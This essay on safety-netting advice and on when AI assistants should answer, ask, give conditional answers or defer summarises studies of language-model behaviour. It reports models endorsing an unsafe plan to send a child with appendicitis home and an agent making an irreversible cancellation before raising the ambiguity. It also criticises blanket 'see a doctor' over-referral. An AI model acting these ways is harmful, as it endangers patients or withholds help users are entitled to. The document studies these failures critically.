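Doctors give this kind of advice often but not always well. Edwards and colleagues found it in 64.5% of the recorded consultations. Just over half of the 390 pieces of advice were generic, like "Any problems in the meanwhile, give me a shout." In 78% of them the doctor gave no timescale. A better example was "If you feel it's no better in a fortnight, come back and see me." The doctors were more specific while planning treatment than while saying goodbye, when the advice may have been partly a polite way to end the conversation.

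Vague advice can do harm. Friedemann Smith and colleagues describe research in which patients whose cancer was diagnosed late had felt dismissed at earlier appointments because the doctor hadn't explained what else might be causing the symptom or what to do if it persisted. They recommend that doctors fit their advice to the patient's own risks and worries, explain the reasons for waiting, and provide something the patient can reread later.

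There is little direct evidence that following these recommendations improves patients' health. Only two of the 64 research articles in the review were randomised trials, and more than half were qualitative studies, such as interviews. *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* points out that a trial might be unethical, since half the patients would go without advice that guidelines recommend. Trials of delayed prescriptions are probably the closest substitute. Most patients in those trials were given a clear condition for acting and a time limit, though they usually had a prescription as well.

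To write a safety net for the headache message, an adviser has to separate facts that already exist from those that don't. The person knows whether the pain came on suddenly and whether they have hit their head, so the adviser should ask. Nobody knows whether they will have a stiff neck tomorrow, so the adviser can only tell them to watch for it. A reply could do both:

> Did this headache start suddenly and is it extremely severe, or have you hit your head in the last three months? If either is true, or if you have any weakness in your face, arm or leg, you need to go to an emergency department now, without waiting for my reply. If not, ibuprofen is fine for most adults. The dose is one or two 200 mg tablets with food, and no more than six tablets in a day. If you're pregnant, take a blood thinner or other regular medicines, or have asthma, kidney disease or a history of ulcers or stroke,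 you should speak to a pharmacist before taking it. The headache will probably fade over the next few days. You need emergency help if you become confused or very drowsy, if part of your body goes weak, or if you get a fever with a stiff neck. If the headache is getting worse, or you still have it a week from now, you should see your doctor even if you can bear it.

The one-week limit is a judgment, and another adviser might choose five days. Either is better than "see a doctor if it persists", because the headache has already persisted for three days and the person couldn't tell whether to go now or wait.

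Safety-netting advice given in a chat stays on the screen, which is a clear advantage over a consultation. Of the 257 problems for which doctors gave such advice, they gave it only in speech for 249, so patients had to remember it. But a chat assistant can't see when someone looks puzzled, as a doctor can. *Safety-netting strategies for primary and emergency care*, a Swedish study that developed recommendations with patients, carers and clinicians, suggests asking patients to explain the plan in their own words. In a chat about a headache, that would feel like an exam. It is more natural to ask, "Is there somewhere you could go tonight if it got worse?", and the answer may show that the person has no car or lives two hours from a hospital.

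### When language models choose between deciding, asking and deferring

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested how language models choose between giving a diagnosis, asking for one more fact and handing the case to a clinician. They took 50 cases from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patients, and presented each with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of its recorded evidence, for a total of 200 states. They didn't tell the models how much evidence was missing. If a model chose to ask, it picked from a list of the remaining questions for that patient, received the recorded answer, and then had to give a diagnosis or hand over the case.

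At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states. They still disagreed in 37 of the 50 states where they had all the evidence. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of states once it had three-quarters of the evidence, while GPT-5.6 Terra deferred more often. Some of the disagreement may come from the settings, since the researchers turned off GPT's reasoning but didn't fix a reasoning setting for the other two models.

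Qwen 3.8 27B asked most often, in 80% of states at the lowest level of evidence and still in 50% when there was nothing left to ask. Asking at that point may be partly reasonable, though it looks like a reflex. Cortico Health Technologies, which uses the same collection of patients, notes that its summaries of them contain no examination findings, vital signs or test results. A doctor with only a list of reported symptoms might want more too. But Gemini asked in only 6% of the states with nothing left to ask, and GPT in 2%.

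The researchers then looked at whether Qwen asked for the right things. In the 105 states where it chose to ask and could get an answer, they compared the fact it picked with one picked at random from the same list:

| After receiving the extra fact | Fact Qwen chose | Random fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Gave a correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Correct, when it gave a diagnosis | 64.8% | 66.7% |

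Yang and Wu call the rise in diagnoses inconclusive, because two statistical methods disagreed narrowly about whether it could be due to chance. The rise in correct diagnoses could easily be due to chance. If the rise in diagnoses is real, choosing its own evidence made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more reliable. In 24 of the 105 pairs, the random fact was the one Qwen had chosen. If a deferral ranks between a correct diagnosis and a wrong one, Qwen's choice led to a better result in 16 of the other 81 pairs, a worse one in 16 and an equally good one in 49.

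Qwen also went through all 200 states with only two options, to decide or abstain. It gave 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones, and abstained 63 times. When it could also ask, 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses (44%) became correct ones or deferrals, but it lost 43 of the 105 correct diagnoses (41%). Qwen therefore seems to have given up right and wrong answers almost indiscriminately. It did turn 15 of the 63 abstentions into correct diagnoses, but overall it ended up with 27 fewer correct diagnoses and about as many wrong ones.

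This is a small experiment with artificial patients. The 50 cases cover 49 diseases, so a rare disease like Ebola appears as often as the common cold. A model could ask only one question, chosen from a ready-made list, while a doctor can ask many and has to come up with them. Most importantly, the collection records each patient's disease but not whether the best move was to decide, ask or defer. The results therefore show that the models differ greatly in when they do each of these, but not which model chooses best.

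### Answering when the facts don't support an answer

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested whether medical models hold back when they should. They had a language model delete key details from multiple-choice medical questions, then gave the models under test an option to abstain. Human reviewers judged a sample of these questions and thought abstaining was right for 77.6% of them. The models abstained in only 13.2% of the cases where the reviewers thought they should.

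When the models abstained, the reviewers agreed 71.4% of the time. Machcha and colleagues take this to mean that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily. But a model that abstained at random would have been right about 78% of the time, so the agreement rate is no evidence that these models abstained on the right questions. The sample may also have been tiny, since the percentages would fit 49 questions with seven abstentions.

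Offering the option to abstain raised the models' uncertainty far more than deleting the details did. That is worrying if it means the models react more to the form of a question than to what is missing from it. But part of the effect may be mechanical, because an extra option gives a model one more thing to be unsure about. The models were also from the GPT-4.1 generation, which is now old.

In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answer from medical exam questions and added the option "I abstain". Models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question and left only the options. The instructions presented the choice as safety-critical, with consequences for patients, unlike an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, where guessing is sensible.

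Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, used a similar method on five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. When the researchers removed the correct option, the models chose a wrong one 55% to 81% of the time on American exam questions and 53% to 82% on African ones. Telling the models to abstain when unsure reduced the average rate of wrong choices from about 70% to 48%. Four of the models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on questions that had a correct answer. Grok 3 improved the most but lost more accuracy than the others.

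Handler and colleagues tested models on 861 realistic health questions, which are closer to ordinary advice than a list of options with the right one missing. The models answered prematurely 73% to 96% of the time when physicians had judged that they needed more context but there was no obvious danger, and 5% to 36% of the time when the question was urgent. They seem much better at detecting danger than at detecting that a fact is missing.

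The higher figures don't necessarily mean that people came to harm. If a question looks harmless and the most likely answer is safe, it can be best to answer on an assumption, even if a physician would have liked to know more. The scores also came from other language models, although separate judges mostly agreed with each other.

Handler and colleagues also tried 191 questions designed to lure models into unsafe answers, and the models gave inappropriate guidance on 78% of them. In one, a user described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan. The message included everything important, so the models failed by not objecting to a bad instruction, and asking more questions wouldn't have fixed that.

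### When "see a doctor" is the whole answer

Models score higher on these tests when they hold back, so the easiest way to do well is to hold back every time. An assistant that tells everyone to see a doctor will never give a wrong diagnosis, but it will also never help anyone with simple decisions, such as whether to take an ibuprofen.

Cortico Health Technologies gave models summaries of 900 synthetic patients and let them flag dangerous conditions that called for urgent tests or a referral. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1.9% of the serious cases but raised a false alarm in 27.7% of the harmless ones. The next four models missed 2.0% to 2.5% and raised false alarms in 26.9% to 29.2%. Models with fewer false alarms usually missed more of the serious cases. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, raised false alarms in 16.9% of harmless cases but missed 15% of serious ones.

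Suppose those rates held in a clinic where 2% of patients had something serious. Out of 1,000 patients, Claude Opus 5.5 would flag nearly all of the 20 serious cases and about 271 of the 980 harmless ones, or roughly 14 false alarms for each serious case caught. Whether this is too many depends on how bad a miss is. The scoring treats a miss as seven times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio the company took from accepted error rates in triage and calls provisional.

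The models couldn't ask follow-up questions, so they had to flag some worries that one answer might have removed. But each flag had to name a danger, which gives the clinician somewhere to start. The company also makes clinical software. AI models, including some in the ranking, helped write the reference answers it used to check its scoring rules.

A bare "see a doctor" mainly protects the adviser from blame. It leaves out how soon to go, why, and what to do until then. If an assistant adds it to every answer, readers also can't use it to judge how serious their problem is, because someone with a dangerous headache gets the same sentence as someone with a blister.

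Models can become more careful and still be useful. When Handler and colleagues gave models questions with enough context to answer, the models asked for clarification or urged medical care only 3.5% of the time on average, and the cautious instruction didn't change this. Another patient described recurring hand tremors without saying what might have triggered them. Without the cautious instruction, Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and some advice for the meantime before recommending that the patient see someone. With the instruction, it mentioned the causes briefly, put the medical evaluation first and explained when to seek emergency care. Its score rose from 0.08 to 0.75 out of 1.

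That second answer was still mostly a referral, but the patient could act on it. It could have been better if it had said how soon to book and suggested noting when the tremor came on, what medicines the patient had taken that day, and how much coffee they had drunk. The doctor will ask about those things, and the patient may have forgotten them by the appointment.

A referral also has to be one the person can act on. Someone who can't get an appointment for three weeks can't follow the advice to "see your doctor in the next few days". The assistant can ask whether they can get an appointment in that time and, if they can't, suggest somewhere they can get help sooner, such as a pharmacy, a walk-in clinic or a telephone advice line.

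## Weighing a question against an immediate answer

Asking someone whether they can see a doctor this week takes one line, and the answer may change where the assistant sends them. Many other questions are harder to justify. The value of information compares asking with only one alternative, which is acting now on the best guess. But an adviser can also give a conditional answer, look the fact up or defer, and one of these may do nearly as much good at a lower price. An adviser should therefore ask when the answer is worth more than the question cost and no cheaper move does as well:

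$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid o]\Big] - c \;>\; \max\{U_{\text{guess}},\ U_{\text{condition}},\ U_{\text{look up}},\ U_{\text{defer}}\}$$

The left side is the expected utility of choosing an action after hearing the answer, minus *c*, the penalty for asking the question. Each figure on the right is the expected utility of another move, minus a penalty for the reading, waiting or lost privacy it imposes on the person.

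*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a study of language models, lists four conditions that make a question worthwhile: a direct answer would have been wrong, the person can answer the question, the model couldn't have got the answer right without asking, and the model knows enough to use the reply. The last condition rules out asking which blood thinner someone takes if the assistant doesn't know how that drug interacts with ibuprofen and can't find out. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) builds this condition into a rule for robots by increasing the penalty for a question by the expected loss from mistakes the robot will still make after hearing the reply.

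### Thresholds for doing nothing, asking and acting

Software designers used this kind of rule long before chat assistants existed. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something, using a classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages. Depending on this estimate, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted an appointment, or drafted one without asking.

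Each option has one utility if the user wants the appointment and another if they don't. Horvitz left the values open, so these are illustrative:

| LookOut's move | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Draft the appointment | 1 | 0 |

Asking is never the best move in hindsight, but it is never the worst either, so it wins when LookOut is unsure. Doing nothing and asking are equally good when the probability that the user wants an appointment is

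$$\frac{1-0.7}{(1-0.7)+(0.8-0)} \approx 27\%$$

and asking and drafting are equally good when it is

$$\frac{0.7-0}{(0.7-0)+(1-0.8)} \approx 78\%$$

LookOut should ask only when the probability that the user wants an appointment falls between these two figures, which correspond to the testing and test-treatment thresholds in medicine. The figures change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted appointment is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work. If the utility of an unwanted appointment drops from 0 to −1, the probability that the user wants one must reach 89% before LookOut drafts it. Users could also set the thresholds themselves.

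When LookOut couldn't identify the day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends doing less but doing it correctly. An adviser does the same by saying "no more than 1,200 mg a day" to someone who hasn't mentioned the strength of their tablets.

According to *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), Paek and Horvitz applied the same reasoning to conversation in 2000, assigning a probability to each thing the person might mean. Chatbots later greatly widened the range of possible replies. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), Herlihy, Neville and colleagues distinguished five strategies and illustrated them with someone who asks whether their outfit is appropriate for an event. The chatbot can refuse to answer, respond directly ("Yes, it is!"), hedge with a long answer covering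 every dress code, clarify by asking up to three questions, or interrogate the person about their height and favourite colour.

The researchers compared these strategies in simulated conversations about films, using GPT-4, now an old model. It mostly responded directly, even to very vague requests. Its recommendations for those requests were better when it began with a few questions. The questions were also quicker to read than the direct answers, which GPT-4 had padded with explanations and long lists.

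Hedging did poorly partly because of how replies were scored. Herlihy and colleagues averaged the quality of all the films in a reply, although a person reading a hedged answer can ignore the parts that don't apply to them. The simulated users also answered every question truthfully and never left the conversation. The researchers measured the burden of a reply by its length, so a short but intrusive question like "Are you pregnant?" would count as one of the least burdensome.

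### The headache in numbers

Suppose the assistant knows everything it needs about the person with the headache except whether they take a blood thinner. There is a 5% chance that they do. Saying "yes" to ibuprofen is worth 1 if it is safe and −50 if it isn't. Recommending another painkiller is worth 0.7 either way, because it is safe but may not work as well. These values are also illustrative.

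| Move | No blood thinner (95%) | Blood thinner (5%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say "yes" | 1 | −50 | −1.55 |
| Recommend another painkiller | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ask, get a truthful answer, then choose | 1 | 0.7 | 0.985 |

Without asking, the assistant should recommend the other painkiller. The question is therefore worth 0.985 − 0.7 = 0.285.

The question is valuable because it lets 95% of people take ibuprofen, the tablet that suits them best. The assistant could prevent the bleed without asking, by recommending the other painkiller to everybody, so the question would still be worth 0.285 if the harm were −500 instead of −50. If the other painkiller were nearly as good as ibuprofen, at 0.95, the question would be worth only about 0.05.

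The assistant could also say, "Yes, unless you take a blood thinner, in which case take paracetamol instead." Suppose that reading the extra words costs everyone 0.02. The result then depends on how many of the people at risk heed the condition:

| Share of people at risk who heed the condition | Average for the conditional answer | Asking beats it if the question costs less than |
| --- | --- | --- |
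| 90% | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| 95% | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.965 | 0.02 |

If slightly fewer than 90% heed the condition, the assistant would do better to recommend the other painkiller to everyone.

A truthful answer isn't guaranteed either. If a share *t* of the people at risk say so when the assistant asks, and a share *h* heed the written condition, asking beats the conditional answer when

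$$c < 0.02 + 2.535\,(t-h)$$

The 2.535 is 5% of 50.7, which is the difference between good and bad advice for someone at risk. If a question identifies no more of these people than a condition does, it is worth asking only if it is less trouble than reading the condition. So the choice depends mainly on whether people overlook a condition they would have noticed as a question. Some probably do, since a reader can skim past "unless" but has to think about a question to answer it. Someone who doesn't know that their apixaban is a blood thinner will get both wrong, and naming the common drugs fixes both.

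When the possible harm is more serious, asking a question becomes more attractive than giving a conditional answer. With a harm of −500, the conditional answer averages only 0.71 even if 99% of people at risk heed the condition.

Asking a question is less attractive if some people respond by closing the window and taking ibuprofen anyway. They average −1.55 instead of 0.985. If more than about 2% of people do this and 99% would heed the conditional answer, the conditional answer is better than asking, even if the question has no downside for everyone else.

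### How many branches a conditional answer can have

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to list each reading of an unclear request with its own answer. Someone who asks a database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" may want the budget to apply to both kinds of film or only to thrillers. The model gives both versions, and the user picks one without another exchange. Saparina and Lapata limited the list to five readings and suggest that a clarifying question may be better when there are more. That limit seldom matters for requests like these, which averaged 2.2 valid answers in one training collection and 2.3 in the other.

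Missing facts can create more possible cases than different readings of a question do. Three yes-or-no facts make eight combinations, but a conditional answer needs only one branch for each different piece of advice. For example, blood thinners, kidney disease and a history of ulcers can all share the branch "speak to a pharmacist first", so the person only has to check whether any of them applies.

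### When to look it up first

An assistant that could find the fact in a file has to decide how long to search before it asks. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, work this out for agents that share one busy person. Let *p* be the probability that the records contain the fact at all, and *α* the probability that one search finds it if they do. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

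$$q(k)=\frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

If *p* is 60% and *α* is 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. That falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two, and 8% after three. Each failure is evidence that the fact isn't there, so even a fairly promising search soon becomes a worse choice than asking a question.

Wang and colleagues count the interruption, the effort of answering, and the delay as separate burdens of asking a question. They find that an agent with other work to do may do better to ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits. A chat assistant can't usually work between messages, but it can ask its question in the same reply as the advice that doesn't depend on the answer. The delay then matters less because the person already has something to use. Wang and colleagues assume in their model that every search result and every reply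 is correct, which makes both searching and asking look safer than they are.

### What people do

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared this theory with human behaviour in their experiments on bartenders and on instructions from friends. Their model starts from expected regret, the average loss from acting without full information:

$$R=\sum_g P(g)\Big[\max_r U(g,r)-U(g,r^*)\Big]$$

Here *g* is what the other person might want, *r* is a possible reply, and *r*\* is the best reply without asking. The chance of asking rises smoothly with regret:

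$$P(\text{ask})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau(R-c)}}$$

The number *c* is the regret at which someone is equally likely to ask or not, and *τ* is how sharply their behaviour changes around that point. The researchers fitted the model to the choices in the bartender experiment, which gave a *c* of 0.18 and a *τ* of 3.6. A bartender can name only the kind of drink the customer probably wants, which is worth 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, or list everything, which always helps but takes effort. Putting the average fitted values into the formulas gives roughly these results:

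| Drinks on offer | Customer's preference | Best reply without asking | Expected regret | Chance of asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Easy to guess | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |
| 4 | Unclear | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |
| 8 | Easy to guess | Name the likely kind | 0.17 | 49% |
| 8 | Unclear | List everything | 0.32 | 62% |

With eight drinks and an unclear preference, listing is tedious and a guess is risky, so asking becomes more likely. Versions of the model that left out the effort or the uncertainty fitted participants' choices less well. The full model still missed some of their habits, such as a preference for whichever kind of drink the description mentioned last. It also predicts that people ask about a third of the time when they have nothing to lose by answering, so they weren't applying a strict cut-off.

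The 120 people in the experiment on instructions became more inclined to ask as soon as there was any uncertainty, but their willingness to act fell in two steps, by 26 points out of 100 when uncertainty was slight and by another 8 when it was greater. When the consequences were serious, their inclination to ask rose by only 4.5 points and their willingness to act fell by 6.6.

The consequences of a mistake may have had only a weak effect because asking a friend standing nearby takes almost no effort. A question may be worth asking even to avoid opening the wrong cabinet, so people would already ask often when the stakes are low and could not ask much more when they are high. The weak effect would then be consistent with the theory, which multiplies the chance of a mistake by how bad it would be. An experiment that made asking burdensome could show whether this explanation is right.

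### Simulating the answer before asking

A language model can estimate the value of a question by playing out the conversation in advance. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, present a method called REVOIR that does this. Suppose someone asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which exists as a 1947 film, a 1994 remake and several television versions. In the researchers' question-answering test, REVOIR takes these steps:

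1. The model writes down five things the person might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one.
2. It drafts five possible questions. For each question and each possible meaning, it writes the reply that such a person would give, updates the weights, and estimates how good its final answer would then be.
3. It drafts an answer to give immediately and scores it against every possible meaning. If the person will be able to object, it also simulates the correction and its own second attempt.
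4. It subtracts the costs to the person and chooses whichever of asking and answering comes out higher. Messages are free up to a set number of words and become more costly beyond that.

The third step is new compared with the headache calculation, which treats the assistant's answer as final. When the person can object, the value of answering now is roughly

$$V_{\text{answer}} = R_{\text{now}} + P(\text{correction}) \times \big(R_{\text{second try}} - C_{\text{correction}}\big)$$

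*R* is the expected quality of an answer and *C* is the burden of correcting it. REVOIR saves computation by setting the probability of a correction to one minus the weight of the most likely meaning.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the person means the 1947 film. The right answer is worth 1, having to answer a question first subtracts 0.1, and having to read and correct a wrong answer subtracts 0.15. Asking is then worth 0.9 and answering immediately is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.955, so the assistant should name the actor from the 1947 film and let the person correct it if necessary. Asking would be better only if the question subtracted less than 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045, because everyone would have to answer it, while only three people in ten would have to correct a wrong answer.

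The researchers tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences like non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions on these tasks, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six percentage points better than a version that always asked. REVOIR probably asked so few questions because it stopped when further answers would no longer have improved its plan. The penalty for asking can't explain it, since each question took only 0.0005 off a score on which satisfying every preference was worth 1.

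In this comparison, REVOIR could learn from examples of other users' preferences. Without them it satisfied 50% to 52%, still better than the trained model. On the other hand, it had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, while the other systems could ask along the way.

On the question-answering test, the benefit was mainly fewer interruptions. With one small model and a fairly generous word limit, REVOIR asked an average of 5.2 questions when its first answer was final. When the user could correct it, it asked 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections, and the quality of its answers rose slightly, from 0.55 to 0.57 out of 1. Questions and corrections together exceeded the original number of questions only with the tightest word limit. A method that kept asking until its uncertainty was low asked more questions when corrections were allowed, 9.9 instead of 3.9, because it could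 not take into account that a correction might be easier.

### When correction fails

Language models played the users in these tests, and they rejected any answer that didn't match the user's intended meaning. People were more lenient when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had them judge 89 of the conversations. The simulated user had rejected 18 of the final answers, but the people would have accepted 10 of those. Most of the 10 looked satisfactory but conflicted with the intended meaning.

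In a pilot study for *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people each reviewed one answer that broke a stated requirement and another that misreported its source. Six noticed the broken requirement, but only one noticed the misreported source. In the main experiment, people who had answered clarifying questions accepted more answers unchanged, including wrong ones. If an assistant asks one question and then relies on the person to catch any remaining mistakes, the person may already have stopped checking.

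Asking can be better than answering even when the person would notice most wrong answers. In the Santa example, if a wrong answer they fail to notice is worth nothing, asking is better once they miss more than about a fifth of the wrong answers.

Whether a person can correct an answer also depends on what was missing. Someone who wanted the 1994 remake will notice if the answer names the actor from the 1947 film, but someone who takes a blood thinner may see nothing wrong with a plain "yes" when they ask whether they can take ibuprofen. An assistant can therefore rely on the person to correct it on many ambiguous requests, but when a fact is missing, it has to ask or state the condition its answer depends on.

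Correction also has to come in time. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts a chatbot's mistake, which the user can notice and discard, with the mistake of an agent that has already changed something. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) adds that even an action that can be remedied can do serious harm first. In one set of tests in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), the model Qwen3.5-27B sometimes made an irreversible cancellation when the request also matched something else. In 63% of those cases, its final message mentioned the other match, too late for the user to choose.

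Advice becomes irreversible when the person acts on it. Someone can reject a draft resignation letter, but they can't take the letter back after their manager has read it. If they ask for help with the wording, the assistant can write a draft and wait for corrections. If they say they are sending the letter in five minutes, the assistant should first ask whether they have another job or enough savings, unless they have already shown that they have thought about this.

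### Working with guesses

The probabilities and penalties in all these calculations are guesses, but many decisions don't require good ones. If we ignore conditional answers and set the penalty for asking about blood thinners at 0.05, with the other headache values unchanged, asking is best whenever the chance that the person takes one is between 0.1% and 83%. An assistant that guesses 2% or 15% instead of 5% will still make the right choice. Errors near a threshold are also fairly harmless, because the two options are almost equally good there. The dangerous error is to leave out a possibility altogether, as when a doctor never thinks of the right disease.

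Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested what happens when a language model supplies the probabilities. In a guessing game, identifying an animal was worth 1 and diagnosing a disease was worth 10. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked a question only if its estimated value exceeded its cost. The researchers compared this with methods that asked a fixed number of questions or stopped at a set level of confidence, tuned separately for each cost:

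| Cost per question | Score when following the rule | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

If its probabilities are accurate, a model that follows the rule can't do worse on average than one that never asks. It did do worse when the penalty for asking was 0.20, so it probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Its probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals. Across all four tasks, the rule did at least as well as the best other method in 18 of 20 comparisons, so the estimates were usually good enough. Accurate estimates matter most when the penalty is high, because the model then has little margin for error.

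The burden of a question is harder to estimate than the probabilities. Dong and colleagues treated every question as equally burdensome, which they acknowledge is a simplification. A fifth question is usually more tiresome than the first, and a question about pregnancy may be routine for one person and painful for another. People also differ in how carefully they read the conditions attached to an answer.

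An assistant can partly tell from the conversation whether someone will tolerate a question. Someone who writes three careful paragraphs probably will, while someone who writes "quick q, boarding now" probably won't. The assistant can also make the question optional: "Do you take any other medicines? If you'd rather not go into it, paracetamol is the safer choice for most people." A person who ignores that question still has a usable answer. Developers can set a general level of caution in their written instructions, but they can't know in advance which users will be in a hurry.

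### Urgent advice before questions

Sometimes the person has already said enough for the assistant to know the first step. If a parent writes that their toddler has swallowed some of a grandparent's heart tablets, the assistant should tell them to call emergency services or a poisons line immediately. It matters which tablets they were, how many are missing and when it happened, but no likely answer would make the call unnecessary, so asking first would only delay it.

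When a child may have swallowed tablets, questions become useful once the parent has the urgent advice, because whoever answers the emergency call will ask the same things. The assistant can write: "Call emergency services or a poisons line now. While you're calling, find the packet and check how many tablets are missing." The assistant can help further if the parent replies, and a parent who doesn't reply has probably made the call.

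The order matters because if the assistant asks its questions first, the parent has to find the packet, count the tablets and type a reply before getting the advice. Giving the advice first delays the questions only by the time it takes to read a sentence.

The headache message mentions no danger signs, so the assistant has no reason to send the person to hospital straight away. But it can name the signs that would mean going immediately, as the sample reply did, so that someone having a bleed doesn't have to wait for a second message.

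### A short procedure

An assistant can apply all this without calculating anything:

1. **Give urgent advice first and ask afterwards** if what the person has already said calls for immediate action. If an emergency is only possible, say which signs would mean going for help now, and then continue with the steps below.
2. **Answer** if no missing fact is likely to change the advice, if the assistant can easily look up the facts that would, or if the person would notice a wrong guess and could correct it before it did any harm.
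3. **Answer with conditions** if a short condition covers the missing fact and the person can tell whether it applies to them.
4. **Ask** if the advice would split into too many branches, or if overlooking a condition could do serious or permanent harm. Include any advice that holds whatever the answer is.

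## What language models do when facts are missing

Language models rarely follow a procedure like this one by default. They answer almost everything, including questions they would label ambiguous if asked. They ask clarifying questions much more often when their instructions mention doing so, but some then question people who have already given enough information.

### Noticing an ambiguity without asking about it

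Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions from a collection of Google searches. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, like "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", which has different answers in the United States and Britain. The models answered each question, and in a separate test they judged whether it was ambiguous. Eight of the ten spotted 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions in the separate test, but no model asked a clarifying question about more than 5% when answering.

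| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0% |

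When given Wikipedia passages on the subject, the models answered more accurately but asked even less, although a passage can't reveal which country the person lives in. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from asking about 2.3% of the ambiguous questions to 0.3%.

Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity without showing it. They are right that models don't show it, but the models were poor at recognising it. GPT-4o called most of the clear questions ambiguous too. If we average each model's accuracy on the clear and ambiguous questions, none of the ten scores above about 62%, and random guessing would score 50%. A model that asked whenever it suspected ambiguity would often have interrupted people unnecessarily. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked for clarification most often, did so slightly more for the clear questions than for the ambiguous ones.

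The instructions told the models to answer directly, and the scoring had no category for a reply that gave both the American and the British date. Some of the silence was also harmless, since someone who got the wrong country's date could have said so.

### Newer models, and two kinds of ignorance

Those models were old; the newest from OpenAI was GPT-4.1. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) tested models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on questions about Indian mutual funds. Each fund comes in a Direct plan and a Regular plan, which hold the same investments but charge different fees. Over the same three years, one fund returned 14.72% a year in the Direct plan and 13.97% in the Regular plan. An investor who asks for "the return" hasn't said which plan they own.

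Given a table with both plans, most of the recent models listed both figures. This is a conditional answer, which is better than a question when there are only two possibilities. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol pointed out what the investor had left open in all of their answers that counted. These two models also scored the answers, and the researchers counted only those on which the two agreed. Five models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, gave nearly all the answers that used one figure without mentioning the other.

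The models did much worse when they received a single figure with an unclear label. In one case, they were asked how much new money had gone into share funds, and the data contained a figure called "growth", which was the change in the funds' total value. GPT-4.1 reported this figure as the new money, although it was nearly three times the true amount. Seven of the eight models made this kind of mistake in 69% to 90% of such answers. GPT-6.1 Sol made it in 30%, and otherwise mostly mentioned the problem or asked about it. Gemini 3.8 Flash is also a new model, but it was among the seven.

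Yadav and colleagues built these situations to see how mistakes arise, so the percentages don't show how often real investors get a bad answer.

Another of their experiments helps distinguish a missing fact about the person from a gap in the model's knowledge. The model has to work out how much tax an investor will owe on a sale, or how much money will reach the investor's bank account. The model can look up the investor's profile.

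When the researchers removed the investor's country of residence from the profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro assumed in all 20 runs that the investor lived in India, without stating this assumption. Only the investor could have supplied that fact. GPT-4.1 applied a tax rule that India had replaced in July 2024, after the model's training data ended. The investor couldn't be expected to know the new rule, but when the researchers added it to the instructions, GPT-4.1 got the tax right in all five runs, compared with none before.

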